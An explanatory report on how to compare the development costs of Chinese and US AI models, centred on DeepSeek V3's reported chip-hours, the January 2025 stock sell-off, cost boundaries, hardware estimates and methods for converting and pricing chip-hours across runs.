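# Comparing the Development Costs of Chinese and US AI Models When Developers Report Different Things

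## What Chinese and US developers disclose about cost

The development cost of an AI model is everything its developer spends to produce it, including chips, electricity, data, staff, and the experiments that precede a release. Very few developers publish that total. Some publish the number of hours their chips ran for one model, others publish annual accounts for the whole company, and many publish neither. A comparison between a Chinese and a US model therefore tends to compare two different quantities. The best-known case began with a small table in a technical report.

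The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that training its V3 language model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia built for China after the US restricted exports of the H100 in October 2022, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. Nearly all of that, $5.328 million, was for pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Extending the length of input the model can handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, or $238,000. Post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000.

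DeepSeek warns that the sum covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a model to find out how much it matters.) DeepSeek calculated the sum by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price, so it also excludes salaries and payments for data, which the warning does not mention.

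### The market reaction of January 2025

In the third week of January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model with abilities like ChatGPT's, and on Monday 27 January investors sold US technology stocks. That day, *A shocking Chinese AI advancement called DeepSeek is sending US stocks plunging* (Goldman and Egan, CNN) reported that DeepSeek had spent $5.6 million on computing power for its base model, while US companies spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their AI technologies. It also mentioned Meta's plan to spend more than $65 billion on AI that year. Fortune (2025) wrote that such efficiency called into question the need for vast capital spending on Nvidia's chips.

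Nvidia fell by nearly 17% and lost $588.8 billion in market value. The Nasdaq index lost 3.1% and the S&P 500 lost 1.5%. Fortune's *DeepSeek* (2025) recorded drops of more than 19% for the chip company Broadcom and more than 15% for the US-listed shares of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Power companies also fell, because investors had bought them expecting data centres to need ever more electricity. Constellation Energy lost 21% and Vistra lost 28%. Semafor's *US tech stocks tumble following launch of China’s DeepSeek* (2025) put the loss across the US stock market at roughly $1 trillion.

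It is impossible to tell how much of this the one cost figure explains, because the figure had already been public for a month and that week's news was about what R1 could do. Whatever its effect on prices, the comparison with Meta's budget was a bad one. DeepSeek's figure covered about two months of work by 2,048 chips, while Meta's $65 billion was a year's budget for a company that trains many models and also runs them for its users. DeepSeek calculated its figure by applying an assumed rental price to the hours its engineers ran on what they called "our cluster", so it had not quite claimed to have "spent" the money. However, DeepSeek itself called the result "total training costs", which contributed to the misreading.

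*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some readers doubted the reported chip-hours. The published figures are consistent with one another. DeepSeek reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which over 14.8 trillion tokens comes to 2.664 million, exactly its pre-training total. It also reported that 2,048 chips took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, which comes to about 182,000 chip-hours. This consistency is weak evidence, since anyone inventing the numbers could have made them agree. But the larger error of January 2025, the comparison with Meta, would remain even if every chip-hour figure in the table were true.

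### The basic terms

DeepSeek gave the cost of a *final training run*, the computing that produced the released model, excluding the experiments and failed runs before it. *Development compute*, which companies usually call research and development compute, is broader and includes all the computing a developer uses to make models. It can be unclear what counts as part of a final run. During V3's post-training, for example, DeepSeek used distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, to pass on reasoning skills from an R1-series model, and its cost table has no column for training the R1-series model.

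A *chip-hour* is one AI chip used for one hour. It is also called a GPU-hour when the chip is a graphics processing unit (GPU), such as the H800. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips uses 49,152 chip-hours per day. Chip-hours are the most durable part of the V3 disclosure because they are a physical quantity that doesn't depend on the assumed price. Readers who disagree with that price can substitute another.

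A *notional rent* is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed market rental price. It is notional because the calculation is the same whether or not anyone rented the chips. If the assumed price were $3 an hour instead of $2, V3's notional rent would be $8.4 million, with no change in what happened in the data centre.

*Capital expenditure* is money spent on assets that last for years, such as chips, servers and buildings. To compare it with the cost of a single run, an accountant must first work out the *amortised cost*, which is the share of an asset's purchase price charged to one period or one training run. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that each of the 2,048 chips cost $40,000, including its share of servers and network, and stays in service for four years. The owner's capital expenditure is then about $82 million. If the whole cluster worked on V3 throughout, the run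 lasted some 57 days, just under 4% of those four years, and its amortised cost is about $3.2 million. The notional rent is still $5.6 million, because rent also has to cover electricity, the building and the landlord's profit. The same machines doing the same work can therefore correctly be said to cost $82 million to buy, $5.6 million to rent for the run, or $3.2 million in amortised purchase price. Outside analysts' estimates for all of DeepSeek's hardware are far higher than $82 million, because the company owned or used more chips than this one cluster contains.

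The costs above are for developing a model. *Inference compute* is the computing used to run finished models for users, and much of the news about cheap Chinese AI concerns this instead. In August, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reported a research firm's finding that one of DeepSeek's later models, V4-Flash, was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. Prices to customers also differ. According to Fortune (2026), in April DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from its larger V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. A price includes the seller's profit or loss, so it is only a loose guide to the cost of running a model and no guide to the cost of developing one. A developer may well spend more on training to get a model that is cheap to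 run.

Developers can report revenue and costs in the same unit, which makes them easy to confuse. In October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models at scale (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils open-source tool to cut AI operating costs for businesses*, Bloomberg). DeepSeek claimed that a cluster using DeepInfer could bring in $38 per GPU-hour at its lower off-peak prices. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka modellerini daha ucuza çalıştıran altyapı açık kaynak oldu* pointed out that this is revenue, and that DeepSeek did not disclose its hardware and electricity costs, so outsiders cannot calculate the profit. The $2 figure from 2024 is also in dollars per GPU-hour, but it is an assumed rent for training, so the ratio of the two figures is meaningless.

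### Kinds of disclosure

Several US developers publish chip-hours. The impression left by the episode of January 2025, that Chinese developers count chip-hours while US companies announce budgets, is therefore only partly right. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares with DeepSeek's 2.788 million. A survey table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists chip-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and for Olmo 3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Some Chinese developers have sold shares to the public and so publish audited accounts. The table below sorts the kinds of disclosure roughly from most to least specific.

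| Kind of disclosure | Chinese example | US example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | DeepSeek, for V3: 2.788 million | Meta, for Llama 3.1 405B: 30.84 million |
| Notional rent of a run or a stage | MiniMax, for one stage of M1: $0.53 million | Allen Institute for AI, for Olmo 3.1: about $2.75 million |
| Audited company expenses | MiniMax, in its Hong Kong prospectus | Alphabet, in its annual report |
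| Group capital expenditure | Alibaba, developer of the Qwen models | Meta |
| Executives' remarks | Lee Kai-fu of 01.AI, on DeepSeek's costs | Sam Altman of OpenAI, on the industry's needs |
| Nothing on chip-hours or cost | DeepSeek, in its model card for V4 | OpenAI, in its 2023 report on GPT-4 |

A published cost can cover only a small part of a model's development. The $0.53 million for MiniMax in the second row covers only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and reward. It excludes the cost of the earlier model on which MiniMax built M1, and of training that model on a further 7.5 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning began. The sum is based on 258,048 chip-hours, which is exactly 512 chips for three weeks, so MiniMax seems to have multiplied the number of chips it set aside by the length of the stage. That would count idle chips as well as busy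 ones. This method is reasonable, but another developer may count only the hours in which chips did useful work, and the two totals would not be comparable without a correction.

Auditors have checked the company expenses further down the table, whereas nobody has audited DeepSeek's chip-hours. But these expenses are reported by company and year, with no separate figure for the cost of a particular model. Capital expenditure at Alibaba or Meta is even harder to link to a model, because both companies buy servers for shops, advertising or social networks as well as for AI.

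Executives' remarks are hard to use. Lee, the founder of a Chinese AI company that competes with DeepSeek, roughly estimated that DeepSeek's models cost 5% to 10% as much as those of leading US rivals, according to The Standard. Lee did not specify which costs, and an estimate of another company's spending is hardly a disclosure. In their story, Goldman and Egan recalled Altman's remark that the AI industry would need trillions of dollars of investment. That remark concerns the future of a whole industry, so it cannot serve as the cost of anything OpenAI has built.

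Disclosure varies by release at least as much as by company or country. OpenAI is in the last row of the table for GPT-4, though it published 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss, and DeepSeek appears at both the top and the bottom. Developers tend to disclose more about models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) they give away. Chinese developers give away more of their strongest models, which explains much of the apparent national divide.

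### Disclosure in late 2026

Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee that its developer discloses the computing used to train it, however. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases from 17 families of downloadable models. They applied 24 yes-or-no pre-training criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard. Only two releases met the criterion for computing used in final training. Some other reports gave chip-hours but did not explain how the developer had counted them or which stage they covered. The stricter standard matters for comparing costs, because chip-hours reported without a method leave the same problem as the MiniMax figure.

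Developers that disclose compute for one model do not always disclose it for the next. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, Islam and Zaman counted ten cases in which the later release lost credit for a compute criterion that its predecessor had met, and six in which it gained credit for one. One of the losses was at the Allen Institute, among the most open developers, whose Olmo 3 did not meet the criterion for final training compute that Olmo 2 had met. DeepSeek's total score, which covers data and methods as well as compute, stayed at 6 out of 24 for three releases and then fell to 5, 4 and 3. The Qwen family's score fell to 3 and then recovered to 5.

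DeepSeek's own documents show this decline in disclosure. The model card for V4, released in April 2026, contains nothing on training compute, energy, training hardware or cost (DeepSeek, 2026). The technical report is much longer and detailed in most respects. Its sections on infrastructure and pre-training give the size of both versions, the number of training tokens (32 trillion for V4-Flash, 33 trillion for V4-Pro) and the settings of the training algorithm, but no chip-hours, rental cost or chip count (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek validated one communication technique on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but this does not establish which chips it used for training. Gizchina noted that Huawei had announced support for running V4 on its chips, while DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used to train the model. For V4.1-Flash, released in September, the corresponding sections of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*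 give the number of tokens (45 trillion) but again no chip-hours or cost (DeepSeek, 2026).

Outsiders can estimate how much computation a training run took even when the developer doesn't disclose it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for every parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses on that token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and V4-Pro uses 49 billion. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, roughly three times as many. Converting operations to chip-hours requires knowing the chip and the *FLOP utilisation*, the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieved, and for V4 both are guesses. OpenAI's gpt-oss has the opposite gap. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists its chip-hours but leaves the number of training tokens blank. V4 and gpt-oss therefore have no published measure of training effort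 in common.

Some developers still publish detailed accounts of chip-hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model (2026)*, an October report on a model for Indian languages, includes a table that divides about 53,000 GPU-hours into seven entries, from 25,147 for the main stage of further pre-training down to 8 for compressing the finished model. Its developers list what they left out, including discarded runs, retries and ablations, and mark the one entry that counts allocated time, including start-up and recovery. The project is far smaller than V4, and its developers have less to hide from competitors, but the report shows that this kind of bookkeeping is possible.

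DeepSeek is preparing for a possible stock market listing, according to sources cited by AsiaOne in August. A listing would require it to publish audited expenses, which would show the company's total spending but not the chip-hours used for its models.

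## Choosing which costs to count

A cost comparison has to start with a question, because the costs to count depend on the question. Someone who wants to train a copy of DeepSeek's V3 needs to count different costs from someone deciding whether to buy DeepSeek's shares. The next step is to write down a *cost boundary*, which is the set of costs, the period and the legal entity that a figure covers. A *like-for-like comparison* requires figures with the same boundary and the same price basis, such as rent or purchase price.

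### From one run to a whole fleet

The narrowest count includes only the final training run, as DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 does. A wider one covers every run behind the model, including experiments and failures. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* includes a guess that V3's pre-training experiments used two to four times as much computing as the reported run. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would bring the total to between $17 million and $28 million. The guess is based on laboratories' usual practice of trying out ideas in thousands of small runs, not on anything DeepSeek disclosed.

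A company's development compute is a broader measure still. Adding the cost of staff and data to it gives something close to the full cost of developing models. Total company expenses also include inference compute, sales and administration.

The purchase price of the hardware a company holds is usually the largest figure, but it leaves out salaries. It also counts chips in full, whereas annual expenses include only their amortised cost. For example, DeepSeek reportedly had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million from January to July 2026, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says*, so its expenses were about 1.2 billion yuan, ignoring tax and other income. In the same months it reportedly spent about 11 billion yuan on buying chips and other equipment and renting servers. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元*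 (2026) rightly warned readers not to calculate the loss from revenue and infrastructure spending.

| Cost boundary | Main costs | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | Computing for the released model | What does it cost to repeat a known recipe? |
| All runs behind one model | The final run, its experiments and failed runs | How much computing does an established laboratory need for one more model? |
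| Company's development compute | Computing for all models and research | How do chip export controls affect a developer? |
| Development compute, staff and data | The above, with salaries and data | What does it cost to catch up from scratch? |
| All company expenses | The above, with inference, sales and administration | Does the company earn a commercial return? |
| Purchase price of hardware held | Chips, servers and networks, at full price | How much capital does a newcomer need? |

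### Matching the boundary to the question

Counting only the final run is right for estimating the cost of repeating a training recipe, provided the recipe is known. Interconnects argued that V3's figure would be true at face value if DeepSeek had also released the training data and code. DeepSeek released the weights and a detailed report, so anyone repeating the work would still have to assemble the data and rewrite much of the software.

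A developer catching up from scratch also has to pay for research into how to build the model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek took several months to develop multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs when it runs. A newcomer can now read about it in DeepSeek's papers. The cost of catching up therefore depends on what others have published, and an estimate should specify which published work the newcomer may use.

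The purchase price of hardware is the natural measure of the capital needed to enter the field. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed this with investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. Liang said that training a model as large as the leading ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting any research. DeepSeek could not afford this even if it spent 50 billion yuan, Liang added (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). The company has since raised about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*). A newcomer that rents its chips needs less money at the start, but the chips' owner, or the owner's lenders, must still provide the capital to buy them.

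Export controls limit the chips a company can obtain, and therefore the computing available for all its research. The low cost of one run on 2,048 chips is poor evidence that the controls have failed. Liang described computing power as DeepSeek's biggest constraint, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of the chip, are a better unit than dollars for judging the controls, because a developer forced to pay smugglers' prices can spend more and still get less computing.

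An investor asking about commercial return needs to compare all of a company's expenses with its revenue for the same period. Counting only development compute would make the company look more profitable than it is, because a popular model continues to cost money after its release. 黄 (2026) makes this point in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* about DeepSeek, whose computing bill now grows with every user request.

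### $5.6 million and $1.6 billion

On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. They called the $6 million headline figure wrong and compared it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

The price of a whole fleet of chips does not show what one training run on a small part of it cost, but some news outlets then used the estimate to argue that V3's training had not been cheap. TechSpot wrote that, according to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek had not created its model at such a low cost. Tom's Hardware suggested in a headline that DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed, citing the number of chips and the $1.6 billion. Patel and colleagues had not concluded that the training was expensive. They wrote that DeepSeek was the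 first to reach this combination of cost and capability.

The two figures are compatible. Heise's *DeepSeek: V3 development is said to have been much more expensive* attributes the $1.6 billion to about 60,000 chips. If the chips last four years, the $944 million covers operating them over that time, and they are never idle, each chip-hour costs about $1.21 and V3's 2.788 million chip-hours cost $3.4 million. If the chips are idle half the time, the run costs $6.7 million. This is a crude average over different kinds of chip, but the two estimates fall on either side of DeepSeek's $5.6 million. V3 used about half a percent of the chip-hours that such a fleet provides in a year.

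Comparing V3 with other final runs is a fairer test of whether it was cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites estimates from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These are 14 to 34 times V3's figure, a much smaller gap than the nearly 12,000-fold one between V3's figure and Meta's annual AI budget. Some of the gap between final runs comes from prices. The Llama estimate is equivalent to about $5.50 for each chip-hour that Meta reported, against DeepSeek's $2, so even these figures are not directly comparable.

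### How reliable is the $1.6 billion?

The SemiAnalysis estimate is based on the firm's own model of who holds which AI chips rather than on DeepSeek's accounts. Patel and colleagues were "confident" only that spending on chips exceeded $500 million. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Heise's breakdown also includes 30,000 H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia made for China, and 10,000 older A100s, for a total of 60,000 chips. Patel and colleagues also mention orders for many more H20s, so it is unclear how many H20s DeepSeek already had.

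Whether DeepSeek had H100s is disputed, because the US had banned their export to China. US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them, but Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek has acknowledged owning A100s, according to the same Reuters report, carried by CTV News. In the leaked transcript, Liang said DeepSeek could obtain some "noncompliant chips" (ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*). This makes Nvidia's account look incomplete, at least for 2026.

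Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang co-founded, and that the two used them for trading and inference as well as training and research. The $1.6 billion is therefore too broad even as a measure of DeepSeek's development hardware. Inference probably accounted for little of it. DeepSeek reported in February 2025 that serving V3 and R1 occupied about 1,800 H800s on average, and SemiAnalysis later observed that the company kept its use of chips for inference to a minimum. There is no comparable figure for trading.

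The strongest evidence against the estimate comes from Liang, who said in May 2026 that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, according to HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司*. Most of it had arrived in the previous month or two, so DeepSeek must have had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before that. Yet the H100s and H800s in the SemiAnalysis estimate would alone equal 20,000 H100s in January 2025, since both chips calculate at the same speed. Liang may have left out chips belonging to High-Flyer, or the transcript of his remarks may be wrong. 虎嗅's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) warns that software transcribed the recording and that numbers may contain errors. Feng (2026) noted in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek did not confirm the document. However, institutions that had invested in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 that it was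 genuine.

DeepSeek's later spending also gives some reason for doubt. It spent about 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, which relays reporting by The Information. That is roughly $180 million, enough for fewer than 7,000 chips at the average price implied by the $1.6 billion. If DeepSeek was waiting for tens of thousands of H20s in January 2025, either High-Flyer paid for them or many never arrived.

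The true figure for January 2025 could plausibly be from a few hundred million dollars to $1.6 billion. Even the low end is far above $5.6 million, so SemiAnalysis was right that V3's final run was a small part of what DeepSeek needed. The estimate is too uncertain to give a precise ratio of DeepSeek's hardware to a US company's.

### Whose costs, when, and for which model

DeepSeek's development cost depends heavily on which companies are counted. Liang told 暗涌Waves in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the fund, High-Flyer, had created DeepSeek as a new company because its language models had nothing directly to do with finance. But DeepSeek later used Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster for which High-Flyer had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export controls of 2022 (BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). Counting only DeepSeek's spending may miss those chips, while counting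 High-Flyer's as well includes the computing it uses for trading.

Soon after V3's release, Interconnects guessed that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million than to the $5.5 million figure then circulating. The company's reported revenue and loss for 2025 imply expenses of only about $150 million. The guess may have been too high, but if DeepSeek's parent paid for much of the hardware, that could also explain part of the gap.

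Many US laboratories rent their computing from cloud suppliers, so the hardware appears in the supplier's accounts and the laboratory reports rent. An analyst can count either the rent or the supplier's capital expenditure, but adding them counts the same chips twice. Comparing one laboratory's rent with another's hardware purchases makes the buyer's computing look too expensive in the year of purchase.

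The period a cost covers can change the comparison as much as the choice of entity does. DeepSeek's infrastructure spending in the first seven months of 2026 was 11 billion yuan, or about $1.6 billion, as much as SemiAnalysis estimated for all of DeepSeek's servers up to January 2025. Comparing that spending with V3's performance would count chips bought in 2026 as a cost of a 2024 model. News reports repeated the $944 million figure for operating costs without specifying a period. It probably covers several years, because over a single year it would come to about $1.80 per chip-hour, nearly all of the rental price DeepSeek assumed, even though it excludes the cost of buying the chips.

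Finally, a figure may cover one model or a family of related ones. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this excludes about $6 million for the base model, V3. A developer without V3 would therefore have had to spend about $6 million in total to produce R1. The $294,000 itself seems to cover more than one run, since DeepSeek described training R1 for 80 hours on 512 chips, which comes to only $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. An analyst calculating the cost of the whole family should count V3 once, however many later models DeepSeek builds on it.

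A full statement of what V3's reported cost covers would be: "The $5.6 million covers V3's final training run on DeepSeek's cluster, over about two months before its release in December 2024, valued at a notional rent of $2 per chip-hour, and excludes experiments, staff and data." Other figures can be described in the same form: "The *amount* covers *these costs* of *this model, family or company*, borne by *this legal entity* from *start date* to *end date*, valued at *rent, purchase price or amortised cost*, and excludes *these other costs*."

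## Comparing final training runs by chip-hours

Chip-hours do not depend on an assumed price, so comparing them can give a different result from comparing published dollar figures. The Stanford AI Index's dollar estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about 30 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, but the Llama model used only 11 times as many chip-hours.

Even when the amount of computing is known, the estimated cost depends heavily on how it is priced. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) tested its estimation method on OPT-175B, a Meta model whose training log recorded 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster, or $1.98 million. The method gave $1.5 million at cloud prices, which is 25% too low, and $0.7 million as the amortised cost of hardware plus energy, which is 65% too low. For BLOOM, an openly developed model of similar size, the two estimates were $2 million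 and about $0.8 million, while the project's grant implied about $1.2 million. A sensible comparison therefore applies one price to every run's chip-hours.

### Published chip-hours

The table applies DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 to every chip-hour, regardless of what each developer paid. Apertus is Swiss, and the other models are American or Chinese.

| Model | Released | Chip-hours | Parameters used per token | Notional rent at $2 |
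|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | November 2025 | 1.376 million (H100) | 32 billion | $2.8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 2.1 million (H100) | 5.1 billion | $4.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.788 million (H800) | 37 billion | $5.6 million |
| Apertus-70B | September 2025 | about 6 million (H200) | 70 billion | $12 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 30.84 million (H100) | 405 billion | $61.7 million |

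The table shows that at least one US company has reported a smaller final run than DeepSeek's. It can't be used to rank the developers by efficiency, because their models differ in size, date and ability. Llama 3.1 is the oldest, for example, and later developers could learn from what Meta published about it.

The table omits the leading models of 2026 because their developers do not seem to publish chip-hours. Published figures for 2026 tend to come from small projects. The figures for the Indian-language model cover only further training of an existing model, so they do not belong in the table.

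The rule of six operations per parameter per token helps explain the gap in chip-hours between V3 and Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 used all of its 405 billion parameters on each of about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts, and its pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing each total by its chip-hours gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per chip-hour for both models, so V3 took fewer chip-hours because it needed less arithmetic.

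The same check gives an odd result for gpt-oss-120b, which is also a mixture of experts. At V3's rate of arithmetic, 2.1 million chip-hours would be enough to train it on more than 80 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash a year later. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the amount of data only as "trillions of tokens". The chips may have done much less useful arithmetic per hour, or the 2.1 million may include reinforcement learning. Either is possible, because OpenAI gives the figure in its description of pre-training but calls it the total for the "training run". The smaller gpt-oss-20b took almost 10 times fewer hours, although it uses only 30% fewer parameters per token, so outsiders could not have worked out either total from the size of the model.

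### How developers count the hours

Olmo 3 is a good test of counting methods because two publications give its hours. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. Running every chip for that long would total 1.376 million chip-hours. But pre-training used only 512 chips for the first 9.5 days, so this method counts about 117,000 chip-hours that the run did not use. The total also includes trial runs to choose the training algorithm's settings and at least a day lost to technical faults during reinforcement learning.

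*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts only the final runs of each stage. It reports 1,120,912 chip-hours for the base model and 96,561 for the further training that made it a reasoning model. The total of 1.217 million is 12% less than the first method gives. The first method's total is closer to the chip-hours a cluster's owner would bill for reserving it, while the smaller total is closer to what a second team would need if nothing went wrong. Neither includes the many experiments behind Olmo 3.

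After releasing Olmo 3, the Allen Institute continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1, using about 113,000 more chip-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 1.376 million chip-hours and $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, but those are the figures for Olmo 3. Including the extra training, Olmo 3.1 took about 1.49 million chip-hours, or $3 million at the same price.

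Research papers sometimes count even fewer hours. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) measures cost in GPU-hours rather than theoretical operations, but excludes warm-up steps and unusually slow ones, such as those in which the system saves its work or restarts. It then multiplies the average time of the remaining steps by the number of steps and chips. The paper calls the result "optimistic" and warns that it does not equal the hours a cluster's owner would bill. A chip-hour total reported without its method could come from any of these counts, so a 10% difference between two models may reflect only how the hours were counted.

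### Converting between chips

The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, but its links to neighbouring chips carry less than half as much data per second. This matters for a mixture-of-experts model like V3, because the chips constantly send tokens to one another during training. DeepSeek found that the chips would spend about as much time communicating as calculating if they did one after the other, so its engineers scheduled the two to overlap and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Counting one H800-hour as one H100-hour is reasonable, though it may slightly overstate the hours V3 would have needed on H100s.

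A chip's speed also depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Many developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format that in theory doubles the speed. It kept attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another) and several other components in more precise formats, so the real gain was smaller. In tests on two smaller models, the error measured in training with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result.

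FP8 makes it easy to misuse a utilisation figure. The H100 and H800 have a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in BF16 and twice that in FP8. V3's pre-training achieved about 343 trillion, which is 35% of the BF16 peak or 17% of the FP8 peak. Either percentage is correct, but an analyst who combines the 35% with the FP8 peak will get half the true number of hours.

Chips from different generations or makers need an explicit conversion. The number of H100-hours equivalent to some other chip's hours is:

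*H100-hours = other chip's hours × (its peak speed × its utilisation) ÷ (H100's peak speed × H100's utilisation)*

An hour on Nvidia's older A100 equals about a third of an H100-hour, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. With other makers' chips, it can be unclear what counts as one chip. The Allen Institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD's MI250X to generate training data for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues counted each MI250X as two GPUs because it contains two processors. They reported these hours separately because they are not directly comparable with H100-hours. Based on peak speed alone, they equal slightly under a million H100-hours.

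The same applies to Huawei's chips and Google's own, called TPUs. An hour on a Huawei chip doesn't equal a fixed number of Nvidia hours, because the chips differ in peak speed, memory and links. Liang Wenfeng's estimate that a leading model needs either 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s implies that one GB300 does the work of four 950s. Peak speeds are often public, but utilisation usually isn't, and a developer new to a chip may take months to reach the utilisation it got on Nvidia's. Comparing hours on different chips requires converting them to arithmetic operations, and the result is only as accurate as the guess about utilisation.

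### Estimating the cost of undisclosed runs

When a developer publishes no chip-hours, an analyst can start from the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × FLOP utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

The part in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour, or 3,600 seconds. In a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s in BF16 at 35% utilisation, for example, one chip performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 3,600 operations per hour, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁸. The run therefore needs about 80 million chip-hours and costs $160 million at $2 an hour.

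The answer depends heavily on utilisation. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured 35.7% on average for models without separate experts and only 22.0% for models with 32 experts. These were small research models, and V3 shows that good engineering can avoid much of the loss. But at 22%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 128 million chip-hours and cost $255 million. If the developer trains in FP8 and still achieves 35% of the higher peak, the run would take only 40 million chip-hours and cost $80 million. The cost varies threefold between these cases, even without counting uncertainty about the price or the number of operations.

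OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how much the choice of price can matter. According to Transformer, leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. That is 54 to 60 million A100-hours, equivalent to 18 to 20 million H100-hours, which would cost $36 million to $40 million at $2 per H100-hour. The AI Index estimate was $79 million. At the common $2 price, GPT-4 cost about seven times as much as V3, compared with 14 times using the published dollar figures. The lower ratio is better for comparing the amounts of computing, but the $36 million to $40 million isn't what OpenAI paid, because H100s were not yet widely available when it trained GPT-4.

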